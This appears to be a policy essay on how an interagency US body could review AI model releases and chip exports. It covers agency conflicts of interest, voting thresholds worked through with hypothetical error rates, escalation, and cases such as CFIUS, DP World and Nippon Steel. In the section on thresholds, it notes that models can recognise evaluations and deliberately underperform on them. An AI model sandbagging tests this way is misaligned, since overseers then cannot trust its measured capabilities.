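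By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The supporters' position makes sense, because an industry gains little from a safety approval that the public doesn't believe. President Ford signed the law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation, while research and development went to a new agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

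The split removed the formal conflict but did not change everyone's habits or guarantee good management. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's regulation. It also recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator, because the NRC lacked clear leadership.

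CAISI's position is somewhat like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, because it tests models for danger inside a department that promotes their sale. The parallel is imperfect because CAISI only advises and can't license models. If Congress gave it that power, the nuclear history would be a reason to move it out of Commerce, or at least to give other agencies a say in interpreting its test results.

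Splitting goals between agencies works less well when the goals concern the same decision. Biber gives the example of separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land, which would need another agency to coordinate them. A model release raises the same problem, because one agency can judge the commercial benefit and another the danger, but someone still has to give the developer one answer.

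### The satellite transfers

The government has also tried giving the lead to a different department. In March 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would move licensing of two technologies, commercial communications satellites and the hot sections of jet engines, from State to Commerce. GAO said the two departments' systems rested on "fundamentally different premises". State controlled these exports as arms, whereas Commerce had to weigh trade as well as security. The rule that lets the Operating Committee decide some cases by majority vote covers both technologies, so the other departments got more say over them at Commerce than they have over ordinary licences.

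A scandal over Chinese rockets ended the arrangement for satellites. Rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in January 1995 and February 1996, and the satellite makers worked with China to analyse the failures, partly because their insurers required it. Commerce decided that a 1994 licence covered the analysis and let it be sent to China, according to The Space Review. The worry was that advice on launching satellites could also improve missiles, since some of the technology is similar.

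In *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*, Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999, and declared that business interests "must not be placed above" national security. The House had first wanted to ban all satellite exports to China. The White House accepted the bill after negotiators weakened the satellite provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

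Complaints then came from the other side. Overseas satellite sales fell from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999, according to Commerce figures in RCR Wireless' *Satellite export may shift back to Commerce*. The head of the aerospace industry's trade association said American companies might have lost nearly 40% of the market because of the transfer. The figures are weak evidence of the transfer's effect because they came from the department that had lost authority over satellite exports and cover a single year, and State was in charge for less than ten months of it. Sales of such expensive products also vary a lot from year to year.

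Even so, the transfer seems to have slowed licensing. The Arms Control Association noted that State assigned fewer people to the work, so some of the delay probably came more from staffing than from State's mission. In 2013 Congress again let the President change which agency licensed satellites, and most commercial ones returned to Commerce the following year.

Each transfer responded to the previous failure but made the opposite failure more likely. Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that Congress was still debating the question and that Boeing and Hughes, one of the manufacturers, had agreed to a $32 million civil penalty. The change of lead agency created an additional risk for the companies, because one department's approval did not protect them if another department later viewed the same conduct differently. For the same reason, an AI developer would want a clearance that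 binds the whole government.

### The NSA and the flaws it can use

The NSA could use a model that hacks well, and its interests conflict. A broad definition of covered models would give it early access to more of them. A narrow release would leave more flaws unrepaired in foreign networks, where its intelligence officers might exploit them. But the agency also protects national security systems, which run much of the same software, so it also has reason to want flaws fixed.

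Biber's theory suggests that an agency's interest in using a flaw will tend to win over its interest in repairing it, because using the flaw produces intelligence reports the agency can show to the President, while repairing it produces no visible result. No public evidence shows that this incentive has influenced a decision about a model, but the test is classified, so outsiders would be unlikely to know.

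The government already has a procedure for a smaller version of this conflict. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for intelligence, military or police work. The current charter, which the White House published in November 2017, created an Equities Review Board with representatives of ten departments and offices: State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA. The NSA takes part through Defense and runs the secretariat. A White House official directs the process.

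An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts try to settle the matter before the board takes it up. The board looks for consensus and, if it can't reach one, makes a preliminary decision by majority vote. An agency then has five business days to contest the result through the National Security Council. Members can also choose something between secrecy and disclosure, such as limiting how the government uses the flaw or warning only certain defenders. If they keep a flaw secret, they have to reconsider that decision every year.

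The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) gives the NSA a large role without letting it decide alone. The NSA handles the paperwork and can argue for secrecy, but Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security also have votes. An AI body modeled on the VEP could leave the NSA in charge of the cyber test and let a board decide what the results mean.

The VEP has weaknesses too. Its charter exempts some flaws, including those covered by agreements with foreign partners, so agencies other than the NSA may never see them. The VEP is also only a policy. Andi Wilson, an analyst at the think tank New America, said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". The cybersecurity coordinator had directed the process, but the White House abolished that post in May 2018 and had to find someone else to run it.

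The board also could not keep considering flaws individually, because it normally meets once a month and a strong model might find hundreds in that time. Members would have to set rules for whole classes of flaws, for example that the government always reports those in hospital software. They would also need to decide whether the NSA may keep secret any flaws it finds while testing a developer's unreleased model, since developers would probably want to know this before they volunteer a model.

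### The National Security Council as convener

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to bring the President together with the heads of the main security departments. Its staff influences decisions by calling meetings, circulating papers and moving disputes from working-level officials to deputy secretaries, cabinet members and finally the President. The NSC doesn't sell chips or run spy networks, so it has fewer interests of its own to protect than a department does. But it works for the President, whose political interests can also affect a case.

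Just Security describes two rules that the NSC coordinated under President Biden. Justice wrote the rule on selling Americans' personal data to certain countries, CISA developed the security requirements, and intelligence agencies supplied threat assessments that informed the choice of countries. Commerce started its rule on connected cars with six vehicle systems and narrowed it to two after public comments and discussion among the agencies.

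The NSC has lost much of its staff since then. In January 2025 the Trump administration sidelined about 160 career officials on loan from other agencies, and dismissed many more that spring. It also removed the national security adviser and gave the job to the secretary of state, who leads one of the departments whose disputes the adviser is supposed to settle. Just Security expects agencies to write conflicting rules as a result. For instance, each might use its own definition of an investor's "verifiable distance" from an adversary. The White House office that reviews regulations is a poor substitute for the NSC because it gets involved late, concentrates on costs and lacks routine access to classified information.

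Most of this is a forecast, and the article compares two successes with rules that agencies had yet to write. BIS also credited the NSC and the Treasury with directing its November 2026 rule on remote computing, which is some evidence against the forecast. But the disputes over AI in 2026 look much like what the critics predicted. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Curi reported that by September Commerce and the White House science office were also competing for influence. The White House denied both accounts. A fully staffed NSC might not have prevented these disputes, but it would have given the officials a regular place to raise them.

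### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Sometimes one department decides a question on its own before the others have discussed it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

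The department had some reason for this. A commander needs to know that a tool will work in a war, and might not be able to rely on one whose supplier sets conditions on its use or can change how it behaves. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

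While the designation was in force, the NSA was using Mythos Preview and the Treasury was trying to get it. The courts had to decide whether Defense had acted lawfully, not whether the designation had left the government as a whole better off. A committee could have asked whether to keep Claude out of weapons systems and still let the Treasury use it to protect banks. Instead, Bessent took the banks' problem to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios.

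The designation also complicates the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA decides whether Anthropic's models are covered and is part of the department that is in litigation with Anthropic. Even if the NSA's director is fair, the company has reason to doubt it. A committee's rules could require an agency to give up the lead on a case while it is in litigation with the developer, but still let it submit evidence.

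### Testing a proposed chair

A designer can start by asking what the proposed chair's agency would gain from each possible decision. Almost every candidate has some stake, so the aim is to avoid a chair whose stake is large, constant and hard for others to see. It also matters whether the agency's leaders would have to answer for both needless delays and harmful releases. The commerce secretary hears from companies about delays, and the NSA's director hears about lost sources of intelligence. A better chair would have to explain both kinds of mistake to Congress.

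| Possible chair | Argument in favour | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Has export powers and the model testers | Promotes the companies it would restrain |
| NSA | Has the hacking expertise and clearances | Can use the models it judges |
| Treasury | Already chairs CFIUS | Does not oversee AI testing |
| Energy | Has laboratories and experience with secrets | Knows nuclear risks better than others |
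| CISA | Exists to protect civilian networks | Has lost more than a third of its staff |
| NSC staff | Runs no competing programme | Depends heavily on each President |

The chair's agency also has to be able to work with American companies. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AI developers to be licensed, recommends against housing an AI regulator in Defense or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would hinder the regulator's work. The NSA's part in the current testing suggests that these limits are manageable when developers volunteer. The limits could matter more if the body had to demand documents or punish a company.

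Every candidate in the table faces a serious objection, but the job can be designed to reduce some of these objections. The chair and the person who casts the agency's vote can be different officials, as on the Operating Committee, though both would still work for the same secretary. If Congress wrote the chair's post, staff and duty to consult into law, the post would be harder to abolish than that of the White House coordinator who once directed the VEP.

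## Choosing the voting rule

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which applied economics to the design of constitutions, describes the basic trade-off in choosing a voting rule. Any rule short of unanimity lets some members impose decisions that harm others without their consent. Requiring more members to agree reduces that harm but slows decisions, because each member whose vote is needed can hold out for concessions. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of harm and delay, so it varies with the kind of decision. A body that decides rarely and can do lasting damage should be willing to bargain over each decision, which a body with hundreds of routine cases can't do.

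This account needs two adjustments for AI. Unanimity protects the members of a committee, but most of the people a bad release could harm have no seat on it. Unanimity also favours the default, meaning whatever happens when the members don't agree. One of five members can keep a model off the market if releasing it requires unanimity, or put it on the market if blocking it does. A charter that merely tells the members to decide by consensus doesn't specify which outcome is the default.

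### Five agencies and one model

Suppose five agencies each decide independently whether to object to a model's release. Each objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how often agencies misjudge models, but they show how much the voting rule matters.

If any objection blocks release, the committee stops 99.8% of dangerous models, because the chance that none of the five agencies objects to one is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24%. But the committee also stops 67.2% of safe models, because all five agencies pass a safe model only 32.8% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). For the other rules, the chance of stopping a model is the sum of the chances of every combination with enough objections.

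| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (consensus to release) | 99.8% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 26.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 83.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 (consensus to block) | 16.8% | 0.03% |

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, or 50 in every 1,000. Compared with a majority rule, the single veto blocks about 8 more dangerous models and about 584 more safe ones. It is the better rule only if missing a dangerous model does more than about 73 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

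If a missed danger is 73 times as bad as a wrongful block, the single veto and the majority work equally well, but requiring two objections is much better than either. It stops 48 of the 50 dangerous models and about 250 of the 950 safe ones, while the single veto stops 639 safe ones. In this example, the single veto is the best of the five rules only when a missed danger is more than about 275 times as bad as a wrongful block. Requiring two objections is best when the ratio is between about 29 and 275, and a majority is best between about 3 and 29.

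These break-even points also depend on how common dangerous models are. If 20% were dangerous, the veto would beat the majority at a ratio of about 15, but if only 1% were, the ratio would have to be about 380. A committee that reviews only models with worrying results on an earlier test should therefore block on fewer objections than one that reviews every release.

The real cost ratio is harder to estimate, but it should be lower for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, than for published weights. The same committee could reasonably use a majority rule for hosted models and a two-objection rule for published weights.

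### Shared evidence and biased members

All of these figures assume that the agencies judge independently. If all five rely on one assessment, such as the NSA's classified test, either all of them object or none do. The committee then blocks 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, whether it requires one objection, three or five. A majority rule among independent agencies blocks more of the dangerous models and fewer of the safe ones, so a second opinion can help more than any change in the voting rule.

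Real agencies would probably fall somewhere between full independence and full reliance on a shared assessment. Suppose they all follow a common assessment for half of the models and judge the rest independently. A majority rule then blocks 76.8% of dangerous models and 12.9% of safe ones, while letting any one agency veto blocks 84.9% of dangerous models and 43.6% of safe ones. To keep some independence, members can read the same test data but write down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's.

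The example also assumes that the agencies are equally good judges and equally inclined to object, which is unrealistic when their missions conflict. If one of the five objects to everything, a single-veto rule blocks every model. A majority rule still works tolerably because at least two of the other four must also object, and the committee blocks 91.6% of dangerous models and 18.1% of safe ones.

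Majority rule is more vulnerable than a single veto to an agency that never objects. With one such member, a majority stops only 65.2% of dangerous models, while the single veto still stops 99.2%. If one member never objects and another always does, their votes cancel out under majority rule, which then blocks 78.4% of dangerous models and 10.4% of safe ones. This is a good reason to prefer majority rule when members lean in different directions, but a weaker one when most lean the same way.

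### Why members may keep quiet

Under a unanimity rule, members might not object even when their own evidence looks bad. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a theoretical paper about juries. If a conviction requires a unanimous jury, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore reason that if their vote matters, the other eleven saw evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict. When enough jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than majority rule would. As the jury grows, the risk of convicting an innocent person disappears under majority rule but not under unanimity.

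An agency on a committee that releases models by consensus is in the same position. In the example where 5% of models are dangerous, a bad result from the agency's own assessment raises the chance of danger to 15.6%. But its objection decides the case only if the other four agencies don't object. If those four have voted honestly, the chance of danger falls to about 0.4% despite the bad result, and the agency should object only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 275 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. The single veto becomes the best rule at the same ratio, and below it members have a reason to withhold objections.

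If every agency reasons this way, silence becomes less reassuring, so some will still object. Suppose a missed danger is ten times as bad as a wrongful block. In equilibrium, an agency with a bad result then objects only about 27% of the time, and the single veto would block about 65% of dangerous models and 24% of safe ones. Under a majority rule, agencies do best to vote honestly at this ratio. That rule would do better on both counts, blocking 84% of dangerous models and 6% of safe ones.

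Officials may not calculate this way. An official who fears blame for a disaster has a reason to object even when the objection is probably mistaken, and a veto lets that official block the decision. At CFIUS, excessive questions seem to be a bigger problem than silence.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to guess which of two jars they had been assigned, and each person privately drew one coloured ball as a clue. Under unanimity, many people voted strategically, choosing the equivalent of a conviction although their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. But the groups of six made fewer wrongful "convictions" under unanimity than under a majority rule, which contradicts the theory's main claim that unanimity makes them more likely.

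*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. The rules led to clearly different results when people could not talk before voting. With discussion, people mostly shared what they knew, the groups decided better, and the choice of rule mattered much less. This was true even in some groups whose members had conflicting interests.

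Unlike laboratory volunteers, however, agencies have careers and budgets that depend on the outcome. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that under unanimity, people can be expected to share everything they know only if everyone knows that they all want the same thing. A majority rule can sometimes support full candour without that condition. Suppose one objection can stop a release, and the Commerce representative, who favours it, has seen a worrying test result. If the representative shares the result, any one of the others could block the release because of it. Under a majority rule, the disclosure is less likely to decide the case, so the representative has less reason to withhold it.

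### The dispute over the licensing chair

The longest American argument about such a voting rule concerns the Operating Committee, where the chair alone decides most disputed export licences. In 2018 Congress told the President to review the whole dispute process and report back within 180 days. The same section of the U.S. Code provides that matters relating to a few technologies "may be decided by majority vote", but doesn't specify who chooses whether to hold a vote. According to Mi-Yong Kim, the former chair, President Clinton's order already required a vote for satellites and jet engines. The word "may" therefore matters mainly for "emerging or foundational technology", which could include some AI.

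Some members of the House wanted to go further. In 2021, during work on the annual defence bill and a bill on competition with China, they proposed an amendment to change the committee's procedure, but it failed. Kim, writing for Bass, Berry & Sims, attributed the proposal to a false belief that Commerce routinely issued licences over the Defense Department's objections. Kim warned that the amendment could have politicised decisions and let any one agency's view dominate. That objection fits a veto much better than a majority vote, in which no single agency can prevail.

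Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took up the complaint in a December 2023 review of BIS, arguing that the licensing process gave Commerce too much power over the departments responsible for security. This criticism doesn't depend on how often the chair overrules Defense, because the present rule lets the chair, a Commerce employee, approve a sale that Defense, State and Energy all oppose. Those three then have to appeal.

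Kim's better argument is that a chair can weigh members' reasons instead of only counting their votes. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the optimal weights for votes in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If members judge independently and both kinds of error are equally harmful and equally likely, each vote should have a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the member is right. A member who is right 90% of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, enough to outvote five of the less accurate members. A good chair can approximate this by giving the Energy Department more weight on nuclear matters and less on others.

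The argument holds only if the chair knows which agency is reliable on which subject and has no stake in the answer. It is doubtful that a Commerce employee would meet both conditions, and the mathematics does not correct for bias in the person setting the weights.

Kim advises a dissatisfied agency to get the regulation changed. That is reasonable if the agency has a way to do so, but Commerce writes the regulations. One bill, H.R. 8036, would let the secretaries of state, defense and energy submit proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, the cabinet-level committee at the top of the licensing system. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 25 votes to 19 on 22 April 2026 (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026).

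The House committee agreed more easily on the voting rule, approving H.R. 7962 by 44 votes to 0 on the same day. Representative Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, had introduced the bill in March. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026) would change "may be decided" to "shall be decided" and extend majority voting to matters relating to Russia and countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, which include China. If the interagency committee can't reach a majority, its chair decides.

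Four agencies vote, so the chair would decide only when they split two to two or when abstentions prevent a majority. If Commerce alone supported a sale of AI chips to China, the sale would fail three to one. If Defense alone opposed it, the sale would go ahead, even if the chair agreed with Defense. Majority voting is therefore not always stricter than the present rule, although its supporters mostly want it to be. The bill's text doesn't make clear whether it also covers the sale to a Malaysian data centre with a tenant in Shanghai, though that is arguably a matter "relating to" China.

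Three departments that lose to the chair today can appeal and win by majority at the next level, but a senior official must sign the appeal, and few cases get that far. The bill would shift the burden of appealing to Commerce whenever the other three departments opposed a sale. It would most affect cases that matter to the staff but not enough to take to an assistant secretary.

The bill's prospects are poor for now. A similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6602* (2024), passed the House by voice vote on 19 March 2024, according to BillSponsor's *House Bill 6602*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee the next day, and it never became law. In June 2026 McCormick proposed adding the new bill's text to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

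The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* does not include the amendment in its list of floor amendments, though that list skips one number. The House passed the defence bill 216–212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. H.R. 7962 itself has apparently not moved since the committee vote in April. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers first pass it or add it to another bill.

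The bill's fallback rule is worth copying whether or not the bill passes. The majority decides when there is one, and otherwise the chair does, so a split committee still reaches a decision. An AI body could use the same rule with a chair who does not also work for one of the voting departments.

### Different thresholds for restricting and relaxing

A body can set different voting thresholds for imposing a restriction and lifting it. The End-User Review Committee needs a majority vote to add a foreign company to the Entity List and a unanimous vote to remove it. If the five agencies used this rule, three of them could block a model, and any one of them could then keep it blocked.

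In the example, a majority wrongly blocks only 5.8% of safe models. But if one objection is enough to keep a model blocked, a safe model that the majority has blocked has a 67% chance of staying blocked at its next review. Even if the agencies start afresh each time, it has a 45% chance of still being blocked after two reviews and a 30% chance after three. In practice the block will last longer, because an agency will often repeat its earlier objection. The benefit of requiring only one objection is that a dangerous model has only a 0.24% chance of getting through a given review.

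Letting four of the five agencies lift a restriction is a reasonable compromise. The chance that a safe model stays blocked falls to 26% after one review and 7% after two, but the chance that a dangerous one gets through rises to about 3% per review. That risk may be acceptable for a model that its developer can switch off.

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis, to watch for risks that no single regulator covers. The council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the whole financial system. Designating a company this way requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members in office, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council. With all ten seats filled, a designation needs seven votes, and the secretary can block it alone. Removing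 a designation requires the same two-thirds vote, including the secretary's.

A high threshold protects companies from a burden that could last for years, but it makes less sense when waiting is dangerous. With five agencies, a two-thirds rule would require four to object, and the committee would then stop barely half of the dangerous models. The council's threshold has not made its policy stable either. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and none was still designated by October 2018. Three were released by the council's own votes and MetLife by a court ruling. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the council tightened its framework for designations in 2023 and proposed partly reversing this in 2026.

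A supermajority rule would give an AI committee of cabinet departments even less stability than it gives the council. Several of the council's members lead agencies that have traditionally had some independence from the White House, and their terms don't all end with the President's. But the secretaries of commerce, defense and energy all serve the same President. If the White House wants a restriction lifted, it may get four votes out of five nearly as easily as three.

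Agencies can also make restrictions easier to impose than to relax by agreeing in advance on what triggers them. Mehta proposes this for the models that AI companies use internally. Controls would normally follow measurements taken over weeks or months, but they would tighten immediately if a model crossed a predeclared threshold for dangerous capabilities. Agencies could agree on the threshold before they knew whose model would cross it, which would make them less tempted to favour or punish a particular company. This approach depends on the test being reliable, and Mehta points out that models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them. Members should therefore still be able to vote for a restriction when the test finds nothing.

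### Falling back from consensus to a majority

The committee that reviews foreign participation in American telecommunications first tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by majority vote. President Trump formalised the committee in April 2020 with Executive Order 13913, and it advises the Federal Communications Commission on whether to grant or keep licences. The attorney general chairs it, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other standing members. Other departments, including State and Commerce, advise without voting. Before the committee recommends a denial or unusual conditions, the chair has to inform the President of the plan and of any opposition to it.

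This order of steps keeps much of the benefit of consensus, because members have to hear each other's objections and look for conditions that address them. But a lone holdout knows the others can eventually outvote it, so it can't demand much for its consent.

A majority may stop listening once it has enough votes. On a committee of three, this can happen as soon as two members agree. Telling the President about the third member's opposition gives those two some reason to negotiate seriously, because they may have to defend their decision. A larger AI committee would need a similar incentive, such as a requirement that the majority answer each dissent in writing.

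### Which rule for which AI decision

The best voting rule for an interagency AI body depends on how much harm each mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how many cases the body has to decide.

| Decision | Suggested rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examine a model more closely | Any one member can require it | A mistake costs only a short delay |
| Allow a hosted model | Seek consensus; if that fails, a majority can block it | The developer can withdraw it later |
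| Allow publication of weights | Two objections out of five block it | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Approve a routine chip sale or rental customer | The chair decides under written criteria | There are too many cases for a vote on each |
| Approve a sale or customer that raises a new policy question | Majority; the chair breaks ties | Written criteria give the chair little to apply |
| Restrict a model in an emergency | The chair acts alone, but the restriction lapses unless a majority confirms it | Waiting for a vote may be dangerous |
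| Lift a restriction | Four votes out of five | One member should not be able to keep it forever |

A single member should be able to require a closer examination, for the same reason that one CFIUS member can force an investigation. In the five-agency example, this rule would catch nearly every dangerous model, though about two-thirds of the safe ones would be examined too. A few weeks of testing is a tolerable delay if the examination has a firm end date. If an agency could keep extending the examination, its power to examine would become a veto over release.

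The rule for published weights is the most debatable. Someone who thinks that a model could help start a pandemic might consider a missed danger far more than 275 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the example would then favour a single veto. But this assumes that every agency judges each model on its merits. If one agency objects to open models on principle, a single veto lets it ban them all. If the rule requires two objections, that agency needs at least one other to object. But the other four agencies in the example would supply that second objection for 59% of safe models, so the President should not appoint a member who will always object.

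For chips and computing power, the chair-decides rule mainly saves time, because even a small share of BIS's caseload is too many disputes for four departments to bargain over. It is fair to the losing departments only if the criteria are clear enough for them to predict the chair's decisions. The November rule on renting out computing power is too new for departments to do that, so the first disputed cases under it should go to a vote, and the chair can apply the results to later cases.

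## Setting the escalation path and the deadlines

Some disputes should go to more senior officials whatever voting rule the committee uses. Senior officials are the right people to answer new policy questions, such as whether the government should let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. They can also break a deadlock between agencies that agree on the facts but weigh them differently. They are poorly placed to settle disputes about the facts. If agencies disagree about whether a model found a software flaw unaided, the case should go back for another test, because a deputy secretary can't judge that better than a CAISI tester.

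### What an appeal should cost

An agency that loses a vote will weigh what it might gain from an appeal against what it would give up, including staff time, a senior official's attention and the goodwill of agencies whose votes it may need next month. If one appeal in four succeeds, appealing is worthwhile only when winning would be worth at least four times what the agency gives up.

Export licensing makes appeals difficult, with five-day limits and required signatures from political appointees, and agencies have traditionally appealed only 5% to 10% of the Operating Committee's decisions. A chair who knows that Defense will seldom appeal can overrule it more readily. If Defense appealed every time, the chair would have a reason to look for a compromise, or to refer hard cases upward instead of deciding them. If agencies appealed half of an estimated 305 disputes a year, ACEP would have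 about three cases a week. Its assistant secretaries would probably delegate them to staff, who may be the same people who disagreed originally.

Sending nearly every decision to the head of an agency can cause long delays, as recently happened at BIS. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* relays a Bloomberg report that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, insisted on personally reviewing nearly every licence application, and that approvals were taking months. At the 2025 rate of about 30,500 applications a year, he would have to review about 120 every working day, with about four minutes for each. The bureau had also lost many of its licensing staff, so Kessler's reviews explain only part of the delay.

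Companies also have a reason to avoid escalation. Brower and Weigel (2025) write in *Are CFIUS Decisions Legally Vulnerable?* that companies have often accepted the committee's terms, and sometimes sold assets, to avoid the publicity of a presidential decision. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the lower level decides well.

It seems better to make an agency explain its appeal in writing than to make it get a senior official's approval. The explanation could be one page that identifies the policy question, or states which facts everyone accepts and why the agency weighs them differently. An agency could appeal the first case under a new rule without any senior signature. The officials who decide the appeal would then have to answer in writing, so that the same question doesn't come back to them a month later.

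### Dubai Ports World

In 2005 DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, agreed to buy the British company P&O, which ran terminals at six American ports. CFIUS cleared the deal in January 2006, at the end of an initial review, which at the time lasted 30 days. Homeland Security had raised concerns but dropped them after the company gave written security assurances. No agency still objected, so nobody asked for a longer investigation. Treasury Secretary John Snow, who chaired the committee, and President George W. Bush learned of the clearance only afterwards.

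Most members of Congress learned of the deal from the news in February. Many in both parties were furious that a company owned by an Arab government would run American terminals less than five years after the attacks of September 2001. Bush threatened to veto any bill that stopped the deal, but on 8 March a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block it. The next day DP World promised to hand the American terminals to an American owner.

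The agencies may well have been right about the risk, since the Coast Guard and the customs service would have remained responsible for security at the ports. But whether a foreign state should run such terminals was a policy question, and the staff answered it without recognizing it as one. Because the staff agreed with each other, they did not escalate the case, so the politicians who had to defend the clearance when the protests began had taken no part in it.

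The law already called for an investigation when a state-owned buyer's deal could affect national security, but the committee read it as allowing them to skip the investigation once its members were satisfied. The Congressional Research Service traces the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 to the ports dispute. The Act established the committee in statute. It also made it harder for staff to clear a sensitive deal alone, because only officials at deputy-secretary level or above could waive an investigation when the buyer was state-owned or the deal involved critical infrastructure. The Act introduced the signed certifications to Congress, which are sent after the committee has finished, so legislators learn of each clearance from the government but have no formal chance to lobby over a pending case.

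An AI body needs similar triggers, based on a case's subject rather than on whether anyone objects. Releasing a powerful model's weights could be one trigger, and selling to a foreign government could be another. A deputy secretary would have to review such a case even if every agency's staff agreed. The list should be short because each trigger adds to senior officials' caseload.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

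Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a state both parties badly wanted to win in the 2024 election, and the steelworkers' union opposed the sale. Donald Trump promised to block it. President Biden said in March 2024 that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned, and Kamala Harris later said the same. Brower and Weigel point out that political officials had traditionally kept quiet about deals under review, but this time the sitting President and both parties' candidates spoke before CFIUS had reportedly finished its analysis.

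According to news reports, Defense, State and the Treasury thought the deal posed little risk or that conditions could address it, while the Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, opposed it. The worry was that Nippon Steel might eventually cut production in the United States and leave the country short of steel. CFIUS doesn't publish its members' positions, so these reports are the main source for them. On 23 December 2024 the committee told Biden that it could not agree.

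Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025, 17 days before leaving office. The companies sued, and the administration gave them until June to abandon the purchase (Pitt and Silverberg, 2025, *CFIUS Reviews Should Be Subject to Judicial Scrutiny*).

The agencies disagreed about how much a distant risk to steel supplies should count, and sending the question to the one official who could settle it was formally a proper use of escalation. But that official had announced an answer nine months earlier. Members who opposed the deal therefore had little reason to bargain over conditions, because a deadlock would probably give them what they wanted, and its supporters had little reason to expect that better evidence would help.

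In April 2025 Trump, by then President, ordered a second review. Most members reportedly told him that conditions could address the risks. On 13 June he allowed the purchase, subject to a national security agreement, and the companies completed it five days later, 18 months after announcing it. The government received a "golden share", which carries special rights instead of an ordinary stake in the profits. It lets the President veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. Nippon Steel also promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028.

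The buyer, the mills and the risk to steel supplies stayed much the same between the two decisions, but the President had changed and the terms had become tougher. The golden share addressed the fear of production cuts, so the second result wasn't simply a reversal. That result might have been available in 2024 if the committee's members had all expected the President to consider it.

Pitt and Silverberg argue that the government should sort deals into tiers, so that an ally's purchase of an old industry gets a lighter review than a Chinese purchase of advanced technology, perhaps by the Treasury and Defense alone. That would save time on many deals, but it would not have helped much here, because a President can comment early whatever the tier. A body can at least record its members' positions in writing, with dates, before it escalates a case, so that a later President or Congress can tell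 what the agencies thought before they knew the outcome.

### Nvidia's H200 chips

Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China before the agencies had begun their review. On 8 December 2025 he announced that approved customers there could buy the H200, an AI chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, in return for a payment of 25% to the US government. Commerce then sent the licence applications to State, Defense and Energy, which had 30 days to respond, according to investingLive, citing a Reuters report.

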